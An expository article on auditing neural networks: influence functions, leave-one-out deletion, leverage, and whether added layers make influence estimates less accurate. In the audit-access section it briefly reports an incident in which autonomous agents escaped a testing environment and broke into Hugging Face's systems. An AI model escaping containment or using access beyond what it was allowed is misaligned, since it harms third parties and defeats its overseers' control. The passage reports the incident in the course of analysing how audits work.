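# Auditing and Tracing Errors in Deep and Shallow Neural Networks

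## What it means to trace an error, and what layers have to do with it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights by running the network on examples with known answers, measuring how far off the outputs are, and repeatedly changing the weights a little to bring the outputs closer. A network trained this way can be right nearly all the time and still get particular cases badly wrong. To find out why, an investigator has to work back from the wrong output, through the weights, to the data that shaped them, because there is no written rule to look up. The common belief that this gets harder with every added layer is partly true. Whether it holds depends on exactly what the investigator is asking, and the belief treats several factors that tend to vary together as one.

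Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that predicted the probability of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The records did show that such patients died less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away. Suppose a network trained on the same records labels one asthmatic patient "low risk", wrongly. An auditor can ask:

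- Which training examples led to the error? Presumably the records of asthmatic patients who got intensive care and lived, though it could also be a handful of records with the wrong label.
- Which parts of the input decided it? The asthma entry is the obvious suspect, perhaps together with the patient's age.
- Which internal steps produced it? Somewhere between input and output the asthma entry pulled the risk down, and an auditor may want to know where, and what else was feeding into that step.

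In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call these data attribution, feature attribution and component attribution, and argue that three separate research communities have been using much the same techniques on them. The simplest technique is to remove something and see what changes. An auditor can blank out the asthma entry or switch off an internal unit and run the network again, which takes a moment. Removing a training example means retraining the whole network without it (leave-one-out retraining), once for every suspect example. Answering the data question this way therefore takes far more computation than answering the other two, even before the number of layers is taken into account.

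"Led to", "decided" and "produced" are all causal verbs, but they don't distinguish between associations, interventions and counterfactuals, which the pneumonia case illustrates. An association is a pattern in observed data, such as the lower death rate among patients with asthma in the records. An intervention is a change that someone makes while holding the rest of the set-up fixed, such as giving asthmatic patients ordinary care and seeing how many die. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a case that has already occurred, such as whether a particular patient who had asthma, got intensive care and lived would have died under ordinary care. As Lipton points out, training optimises a model only to find associations. Many explanations of models also describe only associations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score each part of an input,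 describes most of them as computing associational quantities, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

### The parts of a network

Write one patient as a list of numbers x: age, temperature, 1 or 0 for asthma, and so on. A two-layer network turns this list into a risk score by the formula

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants that training also adjusts (counts of a network's weights usually include them). Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and adds its constant. The network then applies the activation function σ to each sum. A common choice is max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The second layer takes a weighted sum of the activation function's outputs. The first layer is called a hidden layer because its units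 are between the input and the output. A deeper network repeats the pattern, with each layer feeding the next. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in a layer.

Because of the bend, the effect of one input can depend on the others. For example, a toy network might have one hidden unit that computes a risk score of max(0, a − 2s), where a is the patient's age in decades above fifty and s is 1 if the patient has asthma and 0 otherwise. Asthma lowers the score from 3 to 1 at age eighty and from 1 to 0 at sixty, but has no effect at fifty. Without the bend, the score would be a − 2s and asthma would subtract 2 for every patient, so an auditor could read its effect directly from the weight.

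Adding layers without activation functions doesn't make a network harder to read. W₂(W₁x) equals (W₂W₁)x, so a hundred such layers collapse into a single weight matrix, which an auditor can read as easily as any other linear model. The extra layers can still affect training. When people blame depth for making a network's output hard to read, they nearly always mean depth combined with non-linearity.

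Training needs a number to lower. This is the loss, commonly the average over all n training examples of how wrong the output is:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, yᵢ is the right answer for example i, and ℓ might be half the squared difference between output and answer. The gradient ∇L is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes slightly. Gradient descent takes a small step against it,

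θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Back-propagation is the procedure that computes the gradient, working backwards from the output one layer at a time. In practice most training runs compute each step from a small batch of examples, in shuffled order, and start from random weights.

The final weights are therefore the random starting values plus a very long series of small corrections. Each correction depends on the weights at that moment, so an early example changes how later ones affect the model. A large part of the difference between models with and without hidden layers is whether this history affects the finished model. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, note that deep networks trained from different starting weights can end with significantly different final weights and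 about the same loss.

### What an audit needs on file

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can check how and why a system produced an output. Traceability is the degree to which an auditor can follow an output back to the data and steps that caused it. A system can easily have one without much of the other. If a company keeps a simple model behind a closed interface, the company may be able to trace its outputs fully while outsiders can barely audit it. Anyone can inspect a huge network with published weights and data, but its outputs may still be very hard to trace.

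To replay a training run, or to retrain with one thing changed, an auditor needs at least:

- the training data, in the exact version that went into the run, with its labels;
- the order in which the examples came up;
- the random seed, the number from which the software generates the starting weights and usually the shuffling too;
- checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights from various points in training, because some methods measure an example's effect step by step along the way and add it up;
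- run logs with the step size, software versions, interruptions and restarts.

Even with all of these a replay can drift slightly, since parallel hardware may add up numbers in a different order each time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies and gives a long, explicitly incomplete list of what they might open to auditors. The list includes checkpoint histories, training run records, system logs and summaries of the training data. Summaries may be enough to check a claim about where the data came from, but not to find the particular records behind an error. The list does not name the random seed or the order of training examples, although training run records could include both. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) stresses that outsiders depend on the developer, because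 tracing an output to training data typically requires full knowledge of the model's configuration and training, which only the developer has by default.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an incident that shows how far that dependence can go. Autonomous agents run by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the paper, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. These limits did not depend on how many layers the model has.

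More access helps with some auditing tasks more than others. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits on well over a thousand small classifiers per task. Extra queries and a larger auditing model helped more than a view of the hidden layers when the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. But access to the classifier's internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another.

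### How many layers make a network deep

Researchers have not agreed on where shallow networks end and deep ones begin. In his historical survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber reports that he asked experts where shallow learning ends and got no conclusive answer. He settles for calling problems "very deep" when they need a chain of more than ten learnable steps. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) calls a network deep if its depth is greater than 2, counting the hidden layers plus the output layer. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) cites a cutoff of more than three hidden layers, so a network with two hidden layers would be shallow by that rule but deep by the 2018 one.

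Experimental papers use "shallow" just as loosely. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (Rolnick and Tegmark, 2017) uses it to mean a single hidden layer. Basu and colleagues classify a six-layer image network with 2,600 weights as shallow. That makes sense next to the deepest network in their study, which has fifty layers, but a reader who remembers only that "shallow networks are traceable" could easily misjudge which networks were tested. The only safe approach is to check the layer count in each study.

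The other problem is that depth rarely changes alone. Basu and colleagues start with tiny networks trained on the Iris dataset, which holds four measurements for each of 150 flowers. They then test the six-layer network, trained on a tenth of a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the fifty-layer one, which has 25.5 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million photographs. From the first to the last, depth increases, but so do width, the number of weights, the size of the dataset and the computation needed for training. They ran 60,000 training steps on the flowers and 500,000 on the digits. If tracing works on the smallest networks and fails on the largest, any of these differences could be responsible.

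Basu and colleagues ran some controlled comparisons on the flower data. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) repeated that experiment with two sets of networks. One set varied the number of hidden layers and kept each at five units, and the other kept a single hidden layer and varied its width. This is much better, but it still does not isolate depth. With four inputs, three outputs and five units per hidden layer, a network with one hidden layer has 43 weights and biases and a network with eight has 253, so the deeper network is also about six times as large. A fairer comparison would be with a single hidden layer of 31 units, which has 251.

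### Why use many layers at all, and what a linear model keeps

Layers make auditing harder, but one reason to add them is that some functions require far more units without them. Rolnick and Tegmark found that a network with a single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ units to multiply its n inputs together to any desired accuracy, while a network with enough layers needs at most 4n. For twenty inputs, that is 1,048,576 units against 80. The deep network needs fewer because it reuses partial results. It can multiply the inputs in pairs, then multiply the products in pairs until one remains, using about four units per pair. Two hidden layers are enough for most of the saving. In their construction for that case, one can split twenty inputs into five groups of four, use 16 units for each group and another 32 to combine the five results, for a total of 112.

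The theorem's proof requires a smooth activation function whose power series has no missing terms up to a certain order. This rules out max(0, z), although networks trained with that function on twenty inputs showed a similar pattern. The theorem also covers only what a network can compute, and the paper leaves open whether training will find those weights. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that networks with fewer layers are always easier to follow. An auditor would surely rather inspect 80 units holding partial products than a million units holding nothing recognisable, provided that training had actually produced those partial products.

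Lipton makes a related case about models with no hidden layer. He distinguishes three things people may mean by calling a model transparent: a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, each input and weight has an intuitive meaning, or we understand how the training procedure behaves. A linear model with many thousands of inputs fails the first test, and he thinks a compact neural network could do better. A linear model fails the second if its inputs are heavily engineered, meaning combined and transformed from the raw measurements. Linear models often need such inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can work on the raw data. Even simple-looking weights can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

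This seems right, but it is mostly an argument about whether a person can read the model. Lipton grants that linear models have an advantage in training, because one can prove that the procedure converges to a unique solution. (Strictly, this requires a loss with a single lowest point, and two duplicate input features are enough to violate that condition.) Uniqueness is the advantage that matters for tracing an error to its training examples, because a unique solution depends on the data and the chosen loss, not on the random seed or the order of the examples.

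## Exact tracing in a model with no hidden layer, and what added layers change

A linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. It has no hidden layer, and with squared loss its solution is a formula in the training data, so an auditor can calculate exactly what the model would have been without any one record. For a network with hidden layers, the auditor usually has only an approximation, the influence function. Even in linear regression, this approximation underestimates the effect of removing a record, by an amount that can be derived by hand.

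### Deleting one record from a linear regression

Take three records, each with an input x and a label y: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). Someone has mistyped the last label, which should be 3. The model is y = θx, a line through the origin, and least squares gives

θ = Σxy / Σx² = 23/14 ≈ 1.643

Without the bad record the slope is 5/5 = 1, so the typing error raised it by 9/14, or 0.643. An auditor can get the same answer without refitting, using only numbers from the original fit.

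The first of these numbers is the leverage h of a record, the amount by which the model's prediction for that record rises when its label rises by 1. With a single input, h = x²/Σx², so the bad record has leverage 9/14, about 0.64. Its label is 3 too high, which raises the prediction for that record by 3 × 9/14 = 1.93, from 3 to 4.93. The residual e, the label minus the prediction, is therefore only 15/14, or 1.07, much smaller than the error of 3 in the label.

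Dividing by 1 − h brings it back. The leave-one-out residual, e/(1 − h), is the gap between a record's label and the prediction of a model that never saw the record. For the bad record it is (15/14)/(5/14) = 3, exactly the size of the typing error. The same division gives the change in the weights. With several inputs, where X is the table of all the training inputs and ᵀ marks a transpose, deleting record i changes the weights by

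θ₋ᵢ − θ = −(XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), with hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

For the bad record this is −(1/14) × 3 × 3 = −9/14, which is correct to the last digit.

| Record | Leverage | Residual | Leave-one-out residual | Slope without it | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.07 | −0.64 | −0.69 | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| (2, 2) | 0.29 | −1.29 | −1.80 | 1.90 | 0.58 |
| (3, 6) | 0.64 | 1.07 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.60 |

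The largest residual belongs to (2, 2), which is a perfectly good record. An auditor who looked for the worst-fitting record would have accused the wrong one. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure that combines the residual with the leverage, and statisticians now call it Cook's distance:

D = e²h / (p s² (1 − h)²)

Here p is the number of weights and s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p. It measures how far the whole set of predictions moves when the record goes, relative to the noise in the data. (Some later writers use the name more loosely. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, apply it to the plain change in the weights.)

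Even in a model with no hidden layer, the exact effects of deleting single records don't add up to the exact effect of deleting them together. If the bad record had entered the file twice, the slope would be 41/23, or 1.783. Deleting either copy would lower it by 0.140, and deleting both would lower it by 0.783, 5.6 times as much. Deleting one copy has a fairly small effect because the other still pulls the line up. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the general ratio for c identical records, c(1 − h)/(1 − ch), and call the effect amplification. They also describe cancellation, where deleting two records changes a prediction less than deleting one of them. A formula exists for any chosen group, but the auditor has to choose the group first. Hu and colleagues note that a variant of this search is NP-hard even for linear regression, meaning that no known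 method solves every case in reasonable time.

### The influence function

Most models have no closed-form solution, so the deletion formula does not apply. The influence function replaces deletion with a tiny change in a record's weight in the loss. Statisticians developed it decades ago, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into machine learning.

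Let L(θ) be the average training loss, and give one record z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ). Write θ(ε) for the weights at the new minimum. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this with respect to ε, then set ε to zero:

H dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. An auditor usually cares about a particular error rather than the weights, and the chain rule gives the rate of change of the loss on a test case:

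I(z, z_test) = −∇ℓ(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

From right to left, the training gradient gives the direction in which the record pulls the weights. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move, which is less in directions where the loss on the other records would rise steeply. The test gradient converts that movement into a change in the test loss.

The influence I is the effect of giving the record more weight, so a positive value means that the record makes the test error worse. Deleting the record corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −I/n. Basu and colleagues define I in the same way but leave out the minus sign in their sentence about removal. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the opposite convention, in which positive influence means that the record helps. Anyone comparing scores from different papers or software should check the sign convention first, because confusing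 the two makes the most harmful records look like the most helpful ones.

Several assumptions went into the derivation:

- The trained weights are at a minimum of the training loss. If training stopped early, the gradient there is not zero and the first equation is false.
- The loss has second derivatives. Koh and Liang tested what happens without them on a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a sharp corner. Influence estimates considerably overstated the effect of deletions. When they calculated influence with a smoothed version of the loss, the correlation with actual retraining was 0.95.
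- The Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. This makes H⁻¹ exist. Together with strict convexity, which rules out a second minimum elsewhere, it also ensures that "the new minimum" refers to one thing.
- The change is small enough for a straight-line estimate. The derivative is exact for an infinitesimal ε, but a deletion is a finite step of −1/n.

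The three-record example satisfies every assumption except the last. Its Hessian is 14/3 and the gradient of the bad record's loss is −45/14, so the estimated change in slope from deleting that record is −45/196, or −0.230. This gives an estimated new slope of 1.413, but the true new slope is 1, so the estimate accounts for only 36% of the actual change.

The influence function omits the factor 1/(1 − h). The bad record supplies 9 of the 14 units of Σx², the curvature that limits how far the slope moves, so deleting it leaves only 5. The influence function divides the record's pull by 14 instead of 5. Deleting a record with low leverage removes little curvature, so the estimate for (1, 1) captures 93% of the true change. The estimate is therefore worst for unusual records, which are often the ones an auditor is looking for. It puts the effects of deleting (2, 2) and the bad record close together,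 at 0.184 and 0.230, but the true effects are 0.257 and 0.643. Hu and colleagues prove that even in plain linear regression, the understatement can be large enough to rank the wrong record first.

Errors can also offset each other. For a test case with input 3 and correct answer 3, the formula predicts that deleting the bad record will lower the loss by 1.33, and the true fall is 1.86. The prediction is 71% of the true fall, rather than 36%, only because treating the curved test loss as a straight line overstates the fall and so offsets part of the error in the slope.

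### Logistic regression

Logistic regression also has no hidden layer, but it predicts a probability, p̂ = 1/(1 + exp(−θᵀx)), for a yes-or-no label. No formula gives the best weights, so a computer has to search for them. A penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the size of the weights, with λ above zero, makes the loss strictly convex and ensures that there is exactly one minimum. (Without the penalty there may be none: if some combination of inputs separates the yes cases from the no cases perfectly, larger weights always fit better.) With labels of 0 and 1, the two ingredients of the influence function are

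∇ℓ(z, θ) = (p̂ − y)x

H = (1/n) Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI

where I in the second line is the identity matrix. A record that the model gets badly wrong has a large p̂ − y and so pulls hard.

Koh and Liang used this to trace an error similar to the one in the pneumonia case. They trained a logistic regression with 127 inputs on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within thirty days. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. The researchers removed 20 who were not, which left three readmitted children and one other, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 inputs had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. The researchers found it by computing influence scores for one misclassified child. The four children in the training data scored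 30 to 40 times as high as the next most influential patients, and the three readmitted ones had increased the model's error on that child.

Logistic regression has its own version of leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, define it as h = p̂(1 − p̂) xᵀH⁻¹x, where H is now the sum over records rather than the average, and divide the influence estimate by 1 − h as in linear regression. The correction amounts to taking one step of Newton's method on the loss without the deleted record. This step moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to that loss at the current weights. In linear regression the loss is itself quadratic, so the step gives the exact answer. In logistic regression p̂(1 − p̂) changes as the weights move, so a small error remains. Rubinstein and Hopkins deleted groups of between 0.1% and 5% of the training records in five classification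 tasks and refitted the model each time. The corrected estimates followed the true effects closely, while the ordinary ones typically underestimated them.

A strong penalty also closes the gap, because its curvature remains when a record is deleted. On a set of 1,800 dog and fish pictures, each described by 2,048 numbers, Rubinstein and Hopkins found the ordinary estimate accurate only under strong regularisation. In the three-record example, reducing the bad record's leverage to 0.1 takes a penalty that adds 76 to the original 14 units of curvature. The estimate then captures 90% of the effect of deletion, but the slope falls from 1.64 to 0.26, too far for the model to be useful.

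### Layers without non-linearity

The next step is to add depth and nothing else. The arithmetic below is an illustration made up for the purpose, not a published result. Keep the same three records, but write the slope as a product of L weights,

θ = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_L

This is a network L layers deep with one unit per layer and no activation function. It can represent the same lines as before, but the loss is no longer convex in the weights. With two layers, the weights (1.28, 1.28) and (−1.28, −1.28) both give the best slope, while their midpoint, (0, 0), gives a flat line and a much higher loss.

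There are also infinitely many best settings of the weights. Doubling one weight and halving another leaves the slope unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction and the Hessian is singular and has no inverse. The influence formula derived above therefore fails, because it requires H⁻¹.

The repair is to use the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the Hessian in the directions that have curvature and ignores the flat ones. Let g be the list of rates at which the slope changes with each weight. If one adds up the losses of the records instead of averaging them, the Hessian at a minimum is 14ggᵀ and its pseudo-inverse is ggᵀ/(14‖g‖⁴). The training gradient of the bad record is −(45/14)g, and the gradient of the prediction at input x is xg. Multiplying these together, every g cancels:

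xgᵀ × ggᵀ/(14‖g‖⁴) × (−45/14)g = −(45/196)x

That is the same answer as in the single-weight model, whatever the number of layers. The flat directions cause no error because they don't affect any prediction. Full retraining also gives this answer. Without the bad record, every minimum has slope 1, so the starting point doesn't matter as long as the run reaches a minimum.

Extra layers on their own make it unclear which weight is responsible for an error, but not which training example. If w₁ and w₂ are equal, each accounts for half of the estimated fall in the slope. If w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 3.29, about 98% of the fall comes from w₁. The two networks make identical predictions and learned from identical data, so the split reflects only how training happened to divide the slope between the two weights.

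It also raises the curvature. When all L weights are equal, the largest curvature of the summed loss is

14 × L × θ^(2 − 2/L)

which comes to 14 for one layer, 46 for two and about 267 for eight. Basu and colleagues found a consistent rise of this kind as they deepened their flower networks, and suggested that it partly explains why influence estimates got worse. It may well do so in their networks. But here the curvature rises nineteenfold and the first-order estimate of the slope stays at 1.413, so high curvature is not enough to spoil it. The second-order effects are small as well: if one applies the estimated changes to the weights and multiplies them out, the slope is 1.421 with two layers and 1.427 with eight.

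The equivalence holds only if training reaches a minimum and does not penalise the weights. The smallest possible sum of squared weights for a positive slope θ is Lθ^(2/L), so the same penalty setting favours different slopes at different depths. The equivalence also depends on the data determining the slope. The three records do this, but more complicated data may not determine every weight.

That last problem can arise even with no hidden layer. Suppose a linear risk model has an input for asthma, but none of its training patients had asthma. The loss doesn't depend on the asthma weight, so without a penalty gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. That value then becomes part of the risk score when the model is used on a patient with asthma. The Hessian is singular, as in the product example, but here the flat direction affects a prediction, and part of the error traces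 to the random seed rather than to any record. More generally, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that gradient descent on a squared loss with many equally good solutions ends at the one nearest its starting point. The problem comes from having more weights than the data can determine, which is a matter of the model's size rather than its depth.

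### What non-linear units add

In another made-up illustration, the two-weight network has one activation function, so that f(x) = v × max(0, wx), and is trained on the same three records. Starting from w = 1 and v = 1, suitably small gradient steps lead to a slope of 1.643, and deleting the bad record lowers it to 1. Starting from w = −1 and v = 1, the hidden unit outputs zero for all three records, so every gradient is zero and the weights never change. The loss, which is half the sum of the squared errors, stays at 20.5, compared with 1.6 after training from the first start.

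Both networks give the wrong answer for an input of 3, where the correct answer is 3. One predicts 4.93 because of the mistyped label. The other predicts 0, and would still predict 0 if it were retrained from the same starting weight without the mistyped record. Whether the record caused the error therefore depends on the starting weight, unlike in the linear models that the data fully determined.

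A network with many units will rarely get stuck as completely as this. It can still settle into different minima from different starting weights, and these minima may give different predictions for a new case. This makes "the effect of deleting this record" ambiguous, because an auditor could retrain from fresh starting weights or continue from the finished ones. Bae and colleagues call these cold-start and warm-start retraining. With a strongly convex loss, as in logistic regression with a penalty, both reach the same weights. In a neural network they often don't, and the influence function more closely resembles the warm start because it describes the loss only near the finished weights.

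Non-linear networks can also have flat directions like those in the product example. Doubling the weights into a max(0, z) unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. The Hessian of such a network is therefore singular at any minimum where the unit is active, unless a weight penalty or something similar gives these equivalent weights different losses. If training stops before a minimum, the loss may even have negative curvature in some directions. Koh and Liang address this by damping, which adds a positive constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal. In the product example, damping does almost no harm, and the answer approaches that of the pseudo-inverse as λ shrinks. In a non-linear network, damping can alter the estimate, and researchers have had to measure how close the result comes to actual retraining.

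Multilayer networks have no general formula equivalent to the one for linear regression. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that finding the exact effect of a single training example on a multilayer network can be NP-complete in the worst case. Differentiating through the whole training run gives an exact derivative, but only for that run, with its particular starting weights and order of examples. Retraining without the record works for any model, but the change in a single retrained network reflects both the deletion and the randomness of the new run. Averaging over many retrained networks reduces this noise, though halving the uncertainty about one record takes about four times as many training runs.

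## Do more layers make influence estimates less accurate?

An auditor can calculate the influence function for a network with hidden layers, but retraining the network to check the estimates often takes too much compute. Basu and colleagues ran the best-known checks in 2020 and concluded that the estimates are fairly accurate in shallow networks and often wrong in deep ones. Two later studies contradicted this, though they measured somewhat different things. Together, the three studies provide good evidence that influence estimates often fail to predict the results of retraining in large networks, but much weaker evidence that depth is the reason.

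Most of the results below are rank correlations. The experimenters pick a test case and a few dozen training examples, delete each example in turn, retrain, and record how the loss on the test case changes. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the effects, is 1 if the influence function ranks the examples in the same order as retraining does, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

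### The 2020 experiments

Basu and colleagues began with the Iris dataset because the networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, which rules out one source of error. They took the test flower with the highest loss and compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for the top sixth of the training flowers. To save time, they started each retraining run from the already trained weights and ran it for 7,500 steps.

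In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Increasing the width from 8 units to 50 cut the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding hidden layers also lowered it, considerably by the eighth, and the gap between the estimated and actual changes in the weights was particularly large beyond five layers.

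These results may also reflect the number of weights relative to the amount of data. A network with four hidden layers of five units has 133 weights and biases and one with five has 163, while the dataset has 150 flowers. The gap therefore became large at roughly the depth where the weights began to outnumber the flowers. In a network with a single hidden layer, going from 8 units to 50 raises the count from 67 to 403, which also passes 150. This could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the gap comes from having more weights than the data can determine, a problem that weight decay directly addresses.

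The next experiments used image networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, each calculated from the 40 training images with the most influence on it. The small CNN (a convolutional network, which applies the same few weights across the whole image) has six layers, and the numbers in the other networks' names are roughly their layer counts.

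| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the scores fall steadily down both columns. Without it, the CIFAR-10 scores no longer follow that order. LeNet scores 0.09, while VGG13, with more than twice as many layers, scores 0.73. Weight decay lowers the CIFAR-10 scores of VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet18, although it helped a lot on the flower dataset.

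Even the first column is weaker evidence about depth than it appears, because its steepest drop, from 0.87 to 0.51, is between the small CNN and LeNet, which has one layer fewer and seventeen times as many weights. The small CNN has six layers and 2,600 weights. The standard LeNet for images of this size has five layers with weights and 44,426 weights in all, which matches the 44,000 that Basu and colleagues report.

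Only the small CNN's correlation is clearly separate from the rest, and the other drops may be noise. A correlation from 40 pairs is imprecise. The 40 images aren't quite a random sample, but treating them as one gives a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.71 for LeNet and −0.10 to 0.50 for ResNet50.

The correlations also depend on the choice of images. Across test images, the small CNN's correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, so one test image per network is a weak basis for ranking networks. The CNN's correlations fell considerably when the researchers replaced the most influential training images with ones at the 30th percentile of influence. This is mildly good news for auditors, who use the most influential images.

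Basu and colleagues themselves give reasons other than depth for differences in accuracy. They think estimates were better on CIFAR-10 because networks of similar depth are less over-parameterised for that task. They also recovered some of the lost accuracy in deeper networks without removing layers. In one example, raising the weight-decay factor from 0.03 to 0.075 increased the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

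The last test used ResNet-50 and ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs. For each of two test images, a kit fox and a gila monster, the researchers deleted the 50 most influential training images one at a time, retraining for two more passes through the data after each deletion. The correlations between the influence estimates and the retraining results were below 0.15. The researchers then trained for two more passes without deleting anything. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. (The fall must belong to the fox, because the gila monster's loss was only 0.081 to begin with.) They conclude that changes like these can be large enough to hide the effect of deleting one photograph. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about the influence function, because the retraining results used as the standard were mostly noise.

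### Fifty repeats on the same flowers

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano and colleagues suspected that the original flower results were based on too few runs. They trained each network 50 times from different random weights, with and without weight decay. Neither depth nor width had a statistically significant effect on the rank correlation. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier paper's lack of statistical tests.

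This was not a strict replication, because they calculated influence for the last layer only and retrained only that layer after each deletion. With the earlier layers frozen, retraining a network of any depth amounts to fitting a three-class logistic regression on the outputs of its last hidden layer. For five units and three classes, this regression has 18 weights and biases whether the network has one hidden layer or eight, and the loss is convex in them. Depth can therefore affect the result only by changing the regression's inputs. An auditor should expect depth to have a weak effect in such a test even if Basu and colleagues are right about the whole network. The width result is somewhat more informative, because the last layer does grow with width and accuracy still did not change significantly.

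The paper is inconsistent about curvature. According to the text, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rises significantly with width and depth, but the caption under the corresponding plot reports no difference. If the text is right, curvature rose while accuracy stayed about the same, as in the linear chain of weights in the previous section.

The two studies agree on larger networks. Epifano and colleagues ran a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 ten times each, and the accuracy of the influence estimates fell sharply as the number of weights grew. Only the small network on MNIST had a significant correlation. They offer an explanation unrelated to layers. Deleting a record changes its weight in the average loss by 1/n, where n is the number of training records, which is 1/150 for the flower dataset and 1/60,000 for MNIST. The true effect of any single record in a large dataset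 is therefore close to zero and hard to measure.

They also criticize the method of checking the estimates on two grounds. First, the rank correlation was about 0.85 in both of a pair of examples, although the estimates followed the true effects closely (apart from scale) in one and differed significantly from them in the other. Second, the test loss during retraining settled smoothly on the flower data but fluctuated on MNIST, which they take as a sign that the network had left the minimum around which the influence function describes the loss.

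### Five sources of mismatch

Bae and colleagues identified five steps between a full retraining run and the number that influence software prints, each of which can make the two diverge. We write θˢ for the weights at the end of the original training run.

- The *warm-start gap* is the difference between cold-start retraining, from the original random weights, and warm-start retraining, from θˢ.
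- Damping causes the *proximity gap*. A damping constant of λ has the same effect as adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the loss, so a damped estimate describes retraining with a charge for moving away from the old weights.
- Most training runs stop before they reach a minimum. If such a network trains for longer, it changes even when nobody deletes anything, and a retraining run mixes this change with the effect of the deletion. This is the *non-convergence gap*.
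- *Linearisation error* comes from the straight-line estimate. It is the reason that the influence function understated the effect of the mistyped record in the linear regression.
- *Solver error* arises because nobody can invert the Hessian of a large network. For ResNet-50's 25.5 million weights it has about 650 trillion entries, so software approximates the product of the inverse and a vector.

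They call the first three gaps rather than errors, on the grounds that each one separates two reasonable questions about the deleted record.

To measure them, the team deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. For each, they carried out a chain of training runs in which every run added one more of these assumptions, and measured how far the network's outputs on the training data moved from one run to the next. In logistic regression with a penalty, all five were zero to three decimal places. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on a tenth of MNIST, the three gaps were 4.43, 4.06 and 4.94, while linearisation and solver error were 0.001 and 0.002. A language model with two transformer layers showed the same pattern less starkly, with gaps of 57.9, 30.8 and 61.7 against errors of 5.0 and 3.3. (The outputs are on different scales, so the totals aren't comparable between the two.)

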